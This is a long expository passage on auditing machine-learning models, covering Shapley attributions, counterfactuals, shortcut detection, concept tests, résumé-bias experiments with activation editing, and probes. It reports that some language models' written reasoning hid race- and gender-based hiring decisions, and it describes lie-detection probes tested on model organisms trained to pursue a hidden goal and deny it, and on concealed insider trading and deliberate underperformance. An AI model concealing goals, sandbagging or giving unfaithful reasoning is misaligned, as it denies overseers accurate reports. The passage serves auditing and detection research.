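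Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that meet three conditions. The attributions and a base value must add up to the output, a missing input must get an attribution of zero, and if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution must not fall. But the proof assumes the scores v(S) are already defined, and most of the difficulty lies in deciding how to define them.

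### What stands in for a missing input

Most models cannot run with an input missing, so a program has to fill the gap. Suppose the applicant earns £60,000 and owes £40,000, and the program produced the scores in the table by filling gaps with the details of a reference applicant who earns £30,000, owes £5,000 and scores 50.

A different reference applicant also earns £30,000 but owes £40,000, and scores 40. Filling in our applicant's debt changes nothing, because the debts are the same, while filling in her income lowers the score to 30. Income now gets −10 and debt gets 0. The model and the applicant have not changed, but the explanation now attributes the whole difference to her income instead of her debt. Both calculations are correct, because each explains why she scored lower than a different reference applicant.

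Even the way the data are coded can change a feature's attribution. In *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) explain a linear model's prediction for one man, using a baseline in which every input is zero. His gender gets an attribution of 0 if men are coded as 0, but −10 if men are coded as 1, although the models for the two codings make identical predictions. Using average values as the baseline removes this difference, but the baseline gender is then part male and part female, which matches nobody in the data.

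When inputs are correlated, attributions also depend on how the method fills in the inputs it leaves out. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, imagine a firm whose model recommends every man who applies to be a furniture mover and no women. The data include applicants' lifting ability, but the model doesn't use it. Half the applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who don't, and 10% are women who don't. SHAP as Lundberg and Lee first defined it fills in omitted inputs using applicants who share the known values. Since every good lifter in the data is a man, knowing that someone lifts well is enough to predict a recommendation. For a man who lifts well, SHAP therefore gives 0.05 to being male and 0.05 to lifting, so the model appears to use both inputs equally even though it selects only on sex.

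KernelSHAP, a widely used way of estimating Shapley values, fills in missing inputs with values drawn from all applicants, whatever the known inputs are. It gives 0.10 to being male and nothing to lifting. This is the better answer for an auditor asking what the model itself used. However, KernelSHAP runs the model on combinations that may never occur in practice, such as a very high income with a student's outgoings, and the model may behave erratically on them. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) describes a third option, which generates the missing values from a causal account of how the inputs affect one another. A lender would first need such an account, and accurate ones are hard to build.

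Correlation between inputs also makes their rankings unstable from one model to another. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that almost equally good models can rank strongly correlated inputs in opposite orders, and reports that the "most important feature" under SHAP changed in 68% of 77 public datasets. According to the paper, SHAP calculates the right values for each model, so the instability is not an error in SHAP. An auditor should therefore explain the model that made the decision, not a retrained copy.

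One remedy is to score correlated inputs as a group. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) recommends this after proving that attributions to single inputs can fail even for very simple functions. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) computes exact Shapley values for six groups of credit data. This takes only 64 runs of the model for each reference applicant, whereas 20 separate inputs would take over a million. But a group may be too broad to name as a reason for refusing credit. If the group for revolving credit, such as credit cards, counts against someone, the cause could be a high balance, a low limit or heavy use of the limit.

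### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have changed the decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of an applicant who is refused a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have got it with £45,000. When they proposed such explanations, they believed that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation, but the Court of Justice has since rejected that reading.

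The ideal counterfactual is the smallest change that produces the desired result. To find it, a program keeps the model f fixed and searches for an input c that minimises

λ(f(c) − y)² + d(x, c)

where x is the original input and y is the desired output. The first term penalises missing the target, and the second penalises moving far from the original. The program raises λ until c gets close enough to the target.

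The answer depends on how the program measures the distance d. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. They asked what changes to these inputs would have given each student an average prediction. With raw distances, one student would have needed an earlier grade average of −1.6, which is impossible. When they divided each change by how much that input typically varies, the counterfactuals changed the exam score but not the earlier grades. For the two Black students among their five examples, the counterfactuals also changed race to white.

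Those two cases are direct evidence that the predictions depended on race. But Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because other changes, including a change of race, might also have altered the result.

In the loan example, suppose the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 45. With the first reference applicant's debts and her own income, our applicant would have scored 60 and got the loan. With the reference applicant's income and her own debts, she would have scored 40 and been turned down. These results are more useful to her than an attribution of −20, and an auditor can confirm each with one query. However, they hold her other details constant, and in practice a change of income may come with a new job and a shorter employment record. They also do not show the smallest cut in her debts that would get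 her the loan, which would take more queries to find.

### When explanations disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied how often attribution methods conflict and how people respond. They interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at American technology and finance companies, 21 of whom had often encountered conflicting explanations. One recalled a refused loan where one method counted a bankruptcy in favour of refusal and another counted it against refusal.

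The team then compared six methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP, plain gradients and integrated gradients, on four datasets. One dataset had seven inputs for each defendant scored by COMPAS. For a neural network trained on these records, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings for some defendants, meaning that inputs near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Disagreement was generally worse on data about German loan applicants, which have 20 inputs, and worse still on news articles, where most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP ranked regions of an image very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, but integrated gradients and another gradient method, compared pixel by pixel, had a correlation of 0.001.

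In a separate study, 25 researchers and engineers looked at pairs of explanations for the same COMPAS prediction and said which they would rely on. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's general standing, such as its theory or how recent its paper was. Another third concerned whether an explanation matched their intuition, which is a poor way to audit a model that might be doing something unexpected. Of the 14 participants who had met disagreements between explanations in their own work, 12 (86%) used arbitrary rules of thumb or did not know how to settle them. The measurements of disagreement are much stronger evidence than this survey.

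Attribution methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function whose output is the smaller of two inputs. With a baseline of 0 for both and inputs of 1 and 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline to the actual inputs. Shapley values give each input half, because raising either one alone leaves the output at 0. They call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective", so an auditor cannot settle it by calculating more precisely.

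### An impossibility result

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if an input changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) proved that for a wide class of models these predictions can be no better than guessing. The paper cites a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. As the loan example shows, values close to zero do not establish that a rule has no effect.

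The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Completeness here means the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. Linearity means that if a model's output is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

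The first assumption is that the input in question varies continuously around the case, and that the baseline includes values outside the range the auditor is asking about. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest within that range with simple, piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size easily satisfy the second assumption.

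Suppose an auditor sees only the attribution for income and wants to know whether the score would rise or fall if an applicant earned slightly more. Under these assumptions, no rule for reading the attribution can beat random guessing if it has to work for every model in the class. In the paper's terms, specificity cannot exceed 1 − sensitivity. If a rule detects 70% of the rising cases, it cannot be guaranteed to recognise more than 30% of the falling ones, and guessing "rise" at random 70% of the time would do as well.

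The reason is easiest to see in a model with a single input, where completeness requires the attribution to equal the applicant's score minus the average score. If both scores are 50, the attribution is zero whether the score is rising steeply, falling steeply or flat at that point. For models with more inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues show that one can produce any attribution by changing the model's behaviour elsewhere while keeping it fixed near the applicant.

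This rules out a general guarantee for two common uses: advising people which way to change an input, and deciding whether a model is sensitive to an input that it should ignore. Attributions can still succeed with a particular model. They identify the behaviour of linear models, and a plain gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the theorem as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. That is a misreading, because SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy the theorem's requirements, and it is the inference people draw from their scores that fails.

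Trained networks might have helpful regularities that the theorem doesn't account for, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested the explanations of 20 examples per network. Five of the datasets were tables, including one on credit approval, and three were images. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing on both tasks in almost every case. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but on images every method was near chance.

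One proposed alternative is to query the model repeatedly. For ten input features, about 20,000 queries would detect over 90% of cases in which a 5% change in the inputs moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. This assumes a limit on how steeply the output can change. The method takes little compute for one applicant and a few features, but the compute needed grows very quickly with the number of features.

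### Fixing the question in advance

Defenders of attribution argue that many of its failures come from not specifying what question the explanation should answer. According to *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), standard Shapley explanations address why the model gave this output instead of its average output. This comparison may not interest anyone, and there may be no possible applicant who would get the average score.

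Merrick and Taly, who worked at Fiddler Labs, a company that sells explanation tools, propose choosing the comparison first. A refused applicant might want to know how she differs from people who got the loan, so the reference group should be those people. The analyst then calculates Shapley values against each reference and reports how uncertain the average is. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* takes this approach, comparing refused applicants with real applicants who passed, but notes that the Shapley formula cannot determine which passing applicants to use.

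Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) argue in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* that an attribution is a statistic, a short summary of a complicated function. Like any statistic, it is useful only if people know which question it answers. Sarpong and Commey therefore want studies to report the choices behind each attribution, including the reference and what a missing input means.

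This is a good reply to the problem of disagreement, because the two explanations of the loan score no longer conflict once an auditor has fixed the reference applicant. It is a weaker reply to Bilodeau and colleagues, whose theorem already applies to any single baseline fixed in advance. With a fixed baseline, an attribution gives a definite way to divide the gap between the two scores, but it doesn't predict what a pay rise would do. To find that out, the auditor still has to change the income and run the model.

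### Attribution for large language models

The inputs to a language model are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the output to be explained is often the probability of a particular next token. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) describes two tests of the scores that attribution gives to tokens, on models with up to 32 billion weights. If the scores are accurate, the probability should fall sharply when researchers blank out the highest-scoring tokens, but it should not fall much when they blank out all the other tokens instead.

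Such tests are harder to interpret than they look. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that a method can score better because the altered prompt keeps more of the text, and proposes comparing methods only when they keep the same share. A model may also not need the text at all. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) scores whole sentences using only queries to the model. It found that removing the sentences rated important had a limited effect because models can write plausible text from memory. A prompt full of gaps may also be unlike anything in the training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore counts an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effect of changing the input and the model has been trained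 to handle inputs changed in that way. Few existing models would meet the second condition.

Another approach is to have the model list the supplied passages it relied on. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) distinguishes the error of omitting a passage that influenced the answer from the error of listing one that did not. An auditor needs the rates of both errors, because a model can avoid omissions by listing every passage.

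Researchers have also applied attribution to patterns inside a model. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) scored 116 internal features and then altered each one to see its actual effect. The scores from SHAP and integrated gradients correlated modestly with the size of the effects (about 0.26 to 0.28), but they did not reliably show whether a feature pushed the output up or down.

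For now, an auditor who wants to know why a language model rejected a job application would do better to edit the application and rerun the model than to rely on attribution scores. If removing a career gap reverses the answer in most of 50 runs, that is good evidence that the gap contributed to this rejection. Attribution can still help by suggesting which of several hundred sentences to edit first.

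### What an auditor can report

In the loan case, an auditor could report that the applicant scored 30, while a reference applicant earning £30,000 and owing £5,000 scored 50. The Shapley values for this gap are −20 for debt and 0 for income. The report should identify the model version, explain how the program filled in missing inputs, and state that income's zero is the average of +10 and −10. With only two inputs, the auditor can print all four scores, which contain more information than the two attributions.

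The bank's claim that it refused her because of her debts therefore has reasonable support. The attribution points to debt, and a direct query confirms that she would have passed with the reference applicant's debts and her own income. If the two had conflicted, the query should have counted for more, because it tests the bank's claim directly. The auditor should also choose the reference applicant before seeing any results, or have someone other than the bank choose. Otherwise the bank could try several and publish the explanation it likes best.

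## Checking whether a model relies on a shortcut or a protected trait

A paired-input test is the most direct way to check a lender's claim that its model ignores ethnicity. The auditor copies each application in a set, changes only the applicant's ethnicity in the copy, runs both versions through the model and counts how often the decision changes.

Proxies such as name and postcode make a clean edit difficult, and sometimes the auditor does not know which factor to change. For example, a model may rely on a shortcut that nobody thought to test for. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no real connection with the task. Researchers in both explainable AI and mechanistic interpretability have proposed their methods as ways to address both problems.

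### The copyright tag

The case that did most to support the use of explanations comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019). The paper compared two image classifiers, a deep network and an older kind of model called a Fisher vector classifier, on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses accurately.

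The team then made heat maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the model and divides it among the pixels. The deep network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's map highlighted the lower left corner, where a line of text gave the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such text. Nobody had noticed it, because people rarely look through a whole dataset.

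Editing the pictures confirmed that the Fisher vector model relied on the tag. Cutting out the tag greatly lowered that model's score for "horse" but barely changed the deep network's answer. When the team pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector model's answer changed from "car" to "horse". Researchers call this Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans relied on the questioners' facial expressions and could not answer when he couldn't see a face.

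Reading heat maps one at a time is slow, so the team also grouped them automatically. Their program makes a heat map for every horse picture and shrinks the maps to the same small size. A clustering algorithm groups maps that are bright in similar places, and the program uses the similarities to estimate how many well-separated groups there are. A person can then look at a few groups instead of every map. For the Fisher vector model, the program found four groups: horse and rider, hurdles and other riding scenery, a tag on upright pictures, and a tag on wide ones.

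The team had already seen the tag in individual maps, so finding it again was not a hard test of the clustering. But the method also found one new shortcut, in the deep network, which the team had missed when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand. One group of aeroplane maps was bright along the borders, where software had added padding to make the pictures square. The padding on aeroplane pictures was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding strongly affected the output.

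So heat maps can lead people to a shortcut they did not expect, but these cases do not show how many shortcuts the maps missed. Researchers need models whose flaws they already know to measure that.

### When nobody knows what to look for

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer who receives a model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag. They ask whether an explanation would alert her.

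They trained classifiers on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. In the training images for one class, they planted a signal: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To establish which models relied on the signal, they used a paired-input test, adding the signal to images that lacked it and measuring how often the prediction switched to that class. They called a model flawed if its prediction switched more than 85% of the time and normal if it switched less than 10% of the time.

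The researchers tried four attribution methods and scored how similar pairs of heat maps were, from about 0 for random images to 1 for identical ones. On hand X-rays that contained the tag, the flawed model's maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 against an ideal map showing only the tag. An auditor who already suspects a visible tag can therefore get some confirmation from these methods. They worked poorly for the blurred background, even when the researchers tested for it directly.

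The maps also gave false positives. When a normal model received a dog picture with a tag, its maps scored 0.73 to 0.81 against the same kind of ideal map, although the model did not rely on the tag. An auditor who trusted the maps would have wrongly concluded that it did.

If none of the auditor's images contains the tag, no heat map can highlight it, and the auditor can only look for something odd in the rest of the map. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods fail in this case, but their results for hand X-rays are less clear-cut. For three of the four methods, the maps from the flawed and normal models did differ, with similarity scores of only 0.35 to 0.39. Still, an auditor rarely has a normal copy of the model for comparison, and a difference between two maps would not show that a tag caused it.

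They also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some received heat maps, some received a ranking of the training images that most influenced a prediction, and some received results from TCAV, a method that tests for concepts the user names. A control group saw only the predictions.

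People who had not been warned about shortcuts gave the flawed model a median rating of 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds. Explanations made them more hesitant, but not enough to reject the model. Among those who had been warned, only the TCAV group rejected it, with a median rating of 2. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) suggests, more optimistically, that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to compare all kinds of explanation on that task.

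*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested more tools by planting 12 flaws in a classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. A smiley-face sticker made the classifier label a photograph "bullfrog" 96% of the time, and a fork made it choose "cicada" 31% of the time. A texture spread over the whole picture, such as jellybeans, triggered other flaws. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so a standard accuracy test would have given little hint of the flaws.

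The researchers first gave 16 attribution tools images that contained a sticker and measured how well each tool's map matched the sticker's position. Only occlusion consistently beat a simple edge detector. Occlusion covers parts of the image and records how the output changes, which makes it close to a behavioural test.

They then tried nine tools that need no images with the trigger, because they construct pictures that provoke the wrong answer. One thousand people looked at these pictures and tried to pick each trigger from eight options, where guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. The best tools did much better than guessing, but none led people to the right trigger more than half the time, and none worked on the textures in general. Tools that showed what neurons inside the network respond to did worse than tools that targeted the output directly.

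A real audit would probably be harder, because the auditor has no list of eight options to choose from and planted flaws tend to be unusually strong. However, one of the tools found faults that nobody had planted. It searches ordinary photographs for pieces that change a classifier's answer when pasted into another picture. For example, pasting in young children made a classifier mistake a tandem bicycle for a tricycle. An auditor can check such a finding immediately by running the classifier on the picture with and without the children.

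### Testing for a concept

A heat map marks pixels, but the reader has to guess what about them mattered. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which lets the auditor choose the concept to test.

Suppose the auditor wants to know whether a network relies on stripes to recognise zebras. She collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, and records the activations that each produces at one layer. In one of the team's tests, 30 pictures of each concept were enough. A simple probe learns a boundary between the two sets of activations, and the direction v at right angles to this boundary represents "more striped". For each zebra picture x, the program calculates

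S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

where f(x) is the layer's activations, h is the zebra score that the rest of the network computes from them, and ∇h is the gradient of that score. S(x) is positive if a small push in the striped direction would raise the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which this is true, so 80 positive results out of 100 give 0.8. Any two sets of pictures will produce some direction, even a meaningless one. The program therefore repeats the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and discards the concept unless the scores differ reliably from 0.5.

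In two widely used image classifiers, Kim and colleagues found that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the label "apron". They also confirmed an earlier finding that one race was associated with "ping-pong ball". Neither classifier had been explicitly trained to recognise sex or race. A paired-input test would be awkward here because it is hard to change only a person's race in a photograph.

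The team also checked TCAV against a known answer. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions of varying reliability, then removed the captions to see how much each network had depended on them. For cabs and cucumbers, the TCAV scores closely matched that dependence. When 50 people studied heat maps from two of the networks, they identified the more important cue 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

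TCAV's score measures how often a concept raises the output, not by how much, so a high score may reflect a tiny effect on many pictures. The direction for a concept can also include more than the concept's name suggests. When the team behind TCAV sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to "CEO", pinstripes came first, presumably because CEOs often wear pinstriped suits. The direction for "female" might likewise include clothing. TCAV also tests only the concepts an auditor thinks of. In the experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them by name, but the scores for ordinary medical concepts did not reveal the hidden signal.

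### Cataloguing a model's neurons

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool intended to reduce this dependence on guesswork. SemanticLens collects the image patches that most strongly activate each neuron, about 30 per neuron in the main experiments. A second model, such as CLIP, places these patches in a space that it also uses for text, and SemanticLens averages their positions to get one for the neuron. The auditor can then type "watermark" and find the neurons closest to that word. A separate calculation estimates how much each neuron contributed to a prediction.

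The neurons that match none of the expected words may be the most useful to an auditor. Several neurons that were important for a classifier's "ox" label were of this kind. They responded to palm trees, watermarks and Indian people, all of which appeared with oxen in the training pictures. Nobody had to suspect these features beforehand, but a person did have to look at the unexplained neurons and recognise what they responded to.

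To test the effect on the output, the team then generated pictures of an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, with no ox. "Ox" was among the classifier's top five answers for more than half of them. Each of the three cues had much less effect alone, so an auditor who changed one factor at a time might have dismissed them all.

In another 26 classes, the classifier always relied partly on something other than the object, such as snow for "shovel" or a Black person for "steel drum". This is weaker evidence of a fault than the generated ox pictures, because a neuron may contribute to a prediction without ever changing the answer. The catalogue also depends on how well the second model identifies what the pictures show, and neurons that respond to several unrelated things are hard to label.

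### Paired résumés

Paired-input tests are easier with language models, since an auditor can edit text more cleanly than a photograph. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested that year's models on screening job applicants. They took 111 real résumés from information technology and changed the names and pronouns to suggest a Black or White man or woman. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. They measured how much the share of candidates the model selected for an interview differed between groups.

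With a simple prompt, the race gaps were small. When the researchers added realistic details, such as Meta's name, its office locations and a description of its culture from its careers page, the models favoured Black over White candidates and women over men by up to 12 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had race gaps of 6 to 9 points. Deleting the diversity passages from Meta's text made little difference. Having the models give their reasoning first removed most of the race gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

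The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and the reasoning never mentioned either. In one pair, the model described Tamika Williams's skills from government work as "transferable" and accepted her. It rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé, partly on the grounds that his experience was mainly in government and the military.

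A paired-input test can therefore miss bias in situations it doesn't cover. An auditor who had used the simple prompt would have passed models that were biased in more realistic use. The gap between groups can also hide the effect of a name on individual decisions. If changing the name helps five Black candidates and five White ones, the gap is zero even though ten decisions changed. An auditor checking whether a lender's model ignores ethnicity should report the number of changed decisions as well as the gap.

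The number of pairs also limits how strong a claim the test can support. If no decision changes in 111 randomly chosen pairs, the true rate of change could still plausibly be almost 3%. To support a claim that fewer than one decision in a thousand changes, an auditor needs about 3,000 pairs with no changes.

### Removing race and gender from the activations

Karvonen and Marks found the bias by testing behaviour and looked inside the models to repair it. They worked on four open-weight models. To find a direction for race, they ran each model on invented scenarios, such as hiring and credit decisions, that described either Black or White people. At each layer, they subtracted one group's average activations from the other's. They divided each number in the result by how much it usually varies, then scaled the resulting vector to length one to get a direction u. They did the same for gender.

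They then calculated b, the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u. While the model reads a résumé, a program changes every activation v to

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Suppose the midpoint is 3. If an activation measures 5 along the race direction, the program subtracts 2, and if it measures 1, the program adds 2. Every candidate's activation then measures 3 along that direction, and its components at right angles to the direction don't change. The program makes this edit for both traits, at every layer and every token. A simpler edit that set the value to zero badly damaged two of the models.

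The table shows the race gap in interview rates, averaged over the four anti-bias instructions. A positive number means Black candidates had the higher rate, and a negative number means White candidates did.

| Model | Simple prompt | With Meta's details | With Meta's details, after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 2.0 | 11.6 | −0.6 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.9 | 0.5 |
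| Gemma-2 27B | 0.4 | 2.1 | −0.5 |

This is a large improvement, and it is more convincing because the directions came from invented scenarios, not from the résumés used in the test. Some individual results were weaker than the averages. Mistral's gender gap fell from 6.8 points to 2.4, and Gemma-3 12B's grew from 3.6 points to 5.4 with one of the four instructions.

The edit affected more than bias. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. Gemma-3 12B lost the most, and its overall interview rate with Meta's details rose from about 54% to 67%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that cannot fully explain this one, because the model also accepted more Black candidates, the group it had favoured. It accepted about 59% of them before the edit and about 67% of both groups afterwards. An employer would need to know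 about this increase before using the edited model.

### When looking inside is worth the trouble

If an auditor can name the factor and edit it cleanly, a paired-input test takes less work than an internal method and tests the claim more directly. Cutting out the copyright tag gave better evidence than the heat map the team had used to find it. Internal methods are more useful when the factor has many proxies, when no clean edit exists, or when someone has to repair the model.

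Résumés can still reveal race after names are removed. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous résumés, using historically Black colleges (Howard and Morehouse) and mainly White ones (Georgetown and Emory). Mistral and Gemma-3 12B each favoured candidates from the Black colleges by 7.6 points. The same internal edit reduced these gaps to 1.0 and 2.2 points, now in favour of the other colleges, although the researchers had not used any colleges to find the race direction. An auditor using only paired inputs would have to think of each possible sign of race, such as colleges, clubs or neighbourhoods, and test it separately.

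In the college test, changing Emory to Morehouse changes the racial signal but may also change how prestigious the résumé looks, and the paired-input test measures the combined effect. Editing the race direction helps separate the two. That edit removed most of the gap, so race is the likelier explanation. This isn't conclusive, because the direction may include other things that go with race, just as the "CEO" direction included pinstripes.

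Internal methods might also warn of a bias before it appears in behaviour. In an exploratory analysis, Karvonen and Marks found that models with more race- and gender-related internal features affecting their yes-or-no answers tended to show more bias when later given realistic prompts. They had only a few models and many ways to run the analysis, so they drew no firm conclusion. An auditor could use such a result to decide where to test, but not to pass or fail a model.

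Identifying the neurons that respond to a shortcut is not always enough to repair a model. Dreyer and colleagues studied a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs. Some of its neurons responded to reddish skin, plasters and rulers, which should not affect the diagnosis. The team switched off 40 of the 512 neurons in the layer before the output. Adding a red tint to clean pictures still cut accuracy on harmless and other non-melanoma cases by more than 20%, presumably because the remaining neurons also carried information about redness.

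Retraining worked much better. The team removed the affected training pictures, which they had found through the neurons, and added artificial plasters, rulers and similar marks to others at random so that the marks no longer predicted the diagnosis. They had identified what to fix from the catalogue of neurons, but they needed altered pictures to discover that the first repair had failed. An auditor should therefore repeat the paired-input test after any repair and include situations that the developer did not use in making the repair.

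## Reading concepts from a model's activations

Karvonen and Marks had to find a direction for race in a model's activations before they could remove it. An auditor checking a claim about what a model represents also has to find the relevant concept in long lists of numbers. Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google, computes 2,304 numbers for each token at each of its 26 layers, so a conversation of 1,000 tokens produces about 60 million of them.

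Researchers have several tools for turning these numbers into something a person can read.

| Tool | What goes in | What training produces | What comes out for one activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations labelled for one property | A weight for each number, plus a constant | The probability that the property is present |
| Sparse autoencoder | Unlabelled activations | A large dictionary of directions | A short list of internal features and their strengths |
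| Natural language autoencoder | Unlabelled activations, after a warm-up on written summaries | Two language models | A few short passages of text |
| Activation oracle | Activations paired with questions and known answers | One language model | An answer to the auditor's question |

### Probes

The simplest common probe is a logistic regression. For an activation h, it calculates

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

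where w contains one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. The result p always lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a lender's model represents ethnicity. She runs the model on applications from people whose ethnicity she knows, records the activations at one layer, and labels them 1 for one group and 0 for everyone else. She then trains a probe to predict the labels from the activations, without changing the lender's model. Finally, she tests the probe on new applications, where an AUROC of 0.5 would be no better than guessing and 1 would be perfect.

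Labels are harder to get for a property like deception. A fact-checker can establish that a model's statement is false, but not whether the model had the right answer and gave the wrong one. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for avoiding this problem that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in 2025. Each training example starts with an instruction to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, followed by the opening of a factual statement, such as one about the size of the blue whale. The text stops before it becomes clear whether the statement is true. Since the same words follow both instructions, the probe can only learn the difference the instruction made to the activations.

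That probe had AUROCs above 0.96 in its original tests, which included concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance. When Natarajan and colleagues used the same recipe on another model, Gemma 2 9B, it scored 0.374, worse than guessing, on questions that use pressure to make a model contradict facts it otherwise gets right. They trained 2,000 probes and found that the wording of the two instructions accounted for 71% of the variation in performance, while the choice of layer accounted for less than 3%. Instructions about lying under pressure raised the score on those questions to 0.697. Probes trained on examples from the test datasets reached at least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets, so the activations did contain a usable signal, but the general-purpose probe had learned a different one.

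A detector that works on instructed lies may also fail on the lies an auditor cares about. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a detector that separated instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly but could barely tell spontaneous lies from truthful answers.

More varied training data helps. For *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected 163,016 conversations, about half of which contain a false statement. They looked for "knowing falsehoods", statements the model believes are false, whether or not it intends to deceive. They count a model as believing something if the conversation gives clear evidence for it, the model says it when nothing pushes it to say otherwise, or the model had to learn it in training. In the training data, the conversation itself shows that the statement is false. The team then tested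 the probes on conversations that don't show this, such as those where Chinese models give false answers to politically sensitive questions. All four kinds of probe scored at least 0.98 there, except on the smallest model.

They also tested eight model organisms, which are models that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. One of the stronger probes scored between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of them. A much simpler method did about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 compared with 0.908 for the probe. The team asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it assigned to the two possible replies. An auditor should try this method first, since it needs output probabilities but no access to activations.

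### A readable property may have no effect

A probe can read information that the model never uses. For example, a loan model's activation at one layer might consist of two numbers, the first recording ethnicity and the second debt. If the next layer multiplies the first number by zero, a probe can still read ethnicity perfectly, although ethnicity has no effect on the decision. Real networks that receive names and postcodes as input may similarly carry unused traces of them through many layers.

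The probe's direction may not match any concept the model has, either. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a probe that recognised harmful requests almost perfectly. They noted in 2025 that the model might have no single concept of harmful intent, and that the probe might be combining many others, such as violence and danger. Such a probe could detect harmful requests very well and still give a misleading picture of the model's concepts.

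To check a claim that ethnicity doesn't affect decisions, the auditor therefore still has to edit the activations, as Karvonen and Marks did.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Probes, like TCAV, find only what the auditor thinks to look for. Cataloguing neurons, as SemanticLens does, depends less on guesswork, but some neurons are hard to label. For example, one well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

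The usual explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has numbers in an activation. It does so by giving each concept a direction, so that an activation is a weighted sum:

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

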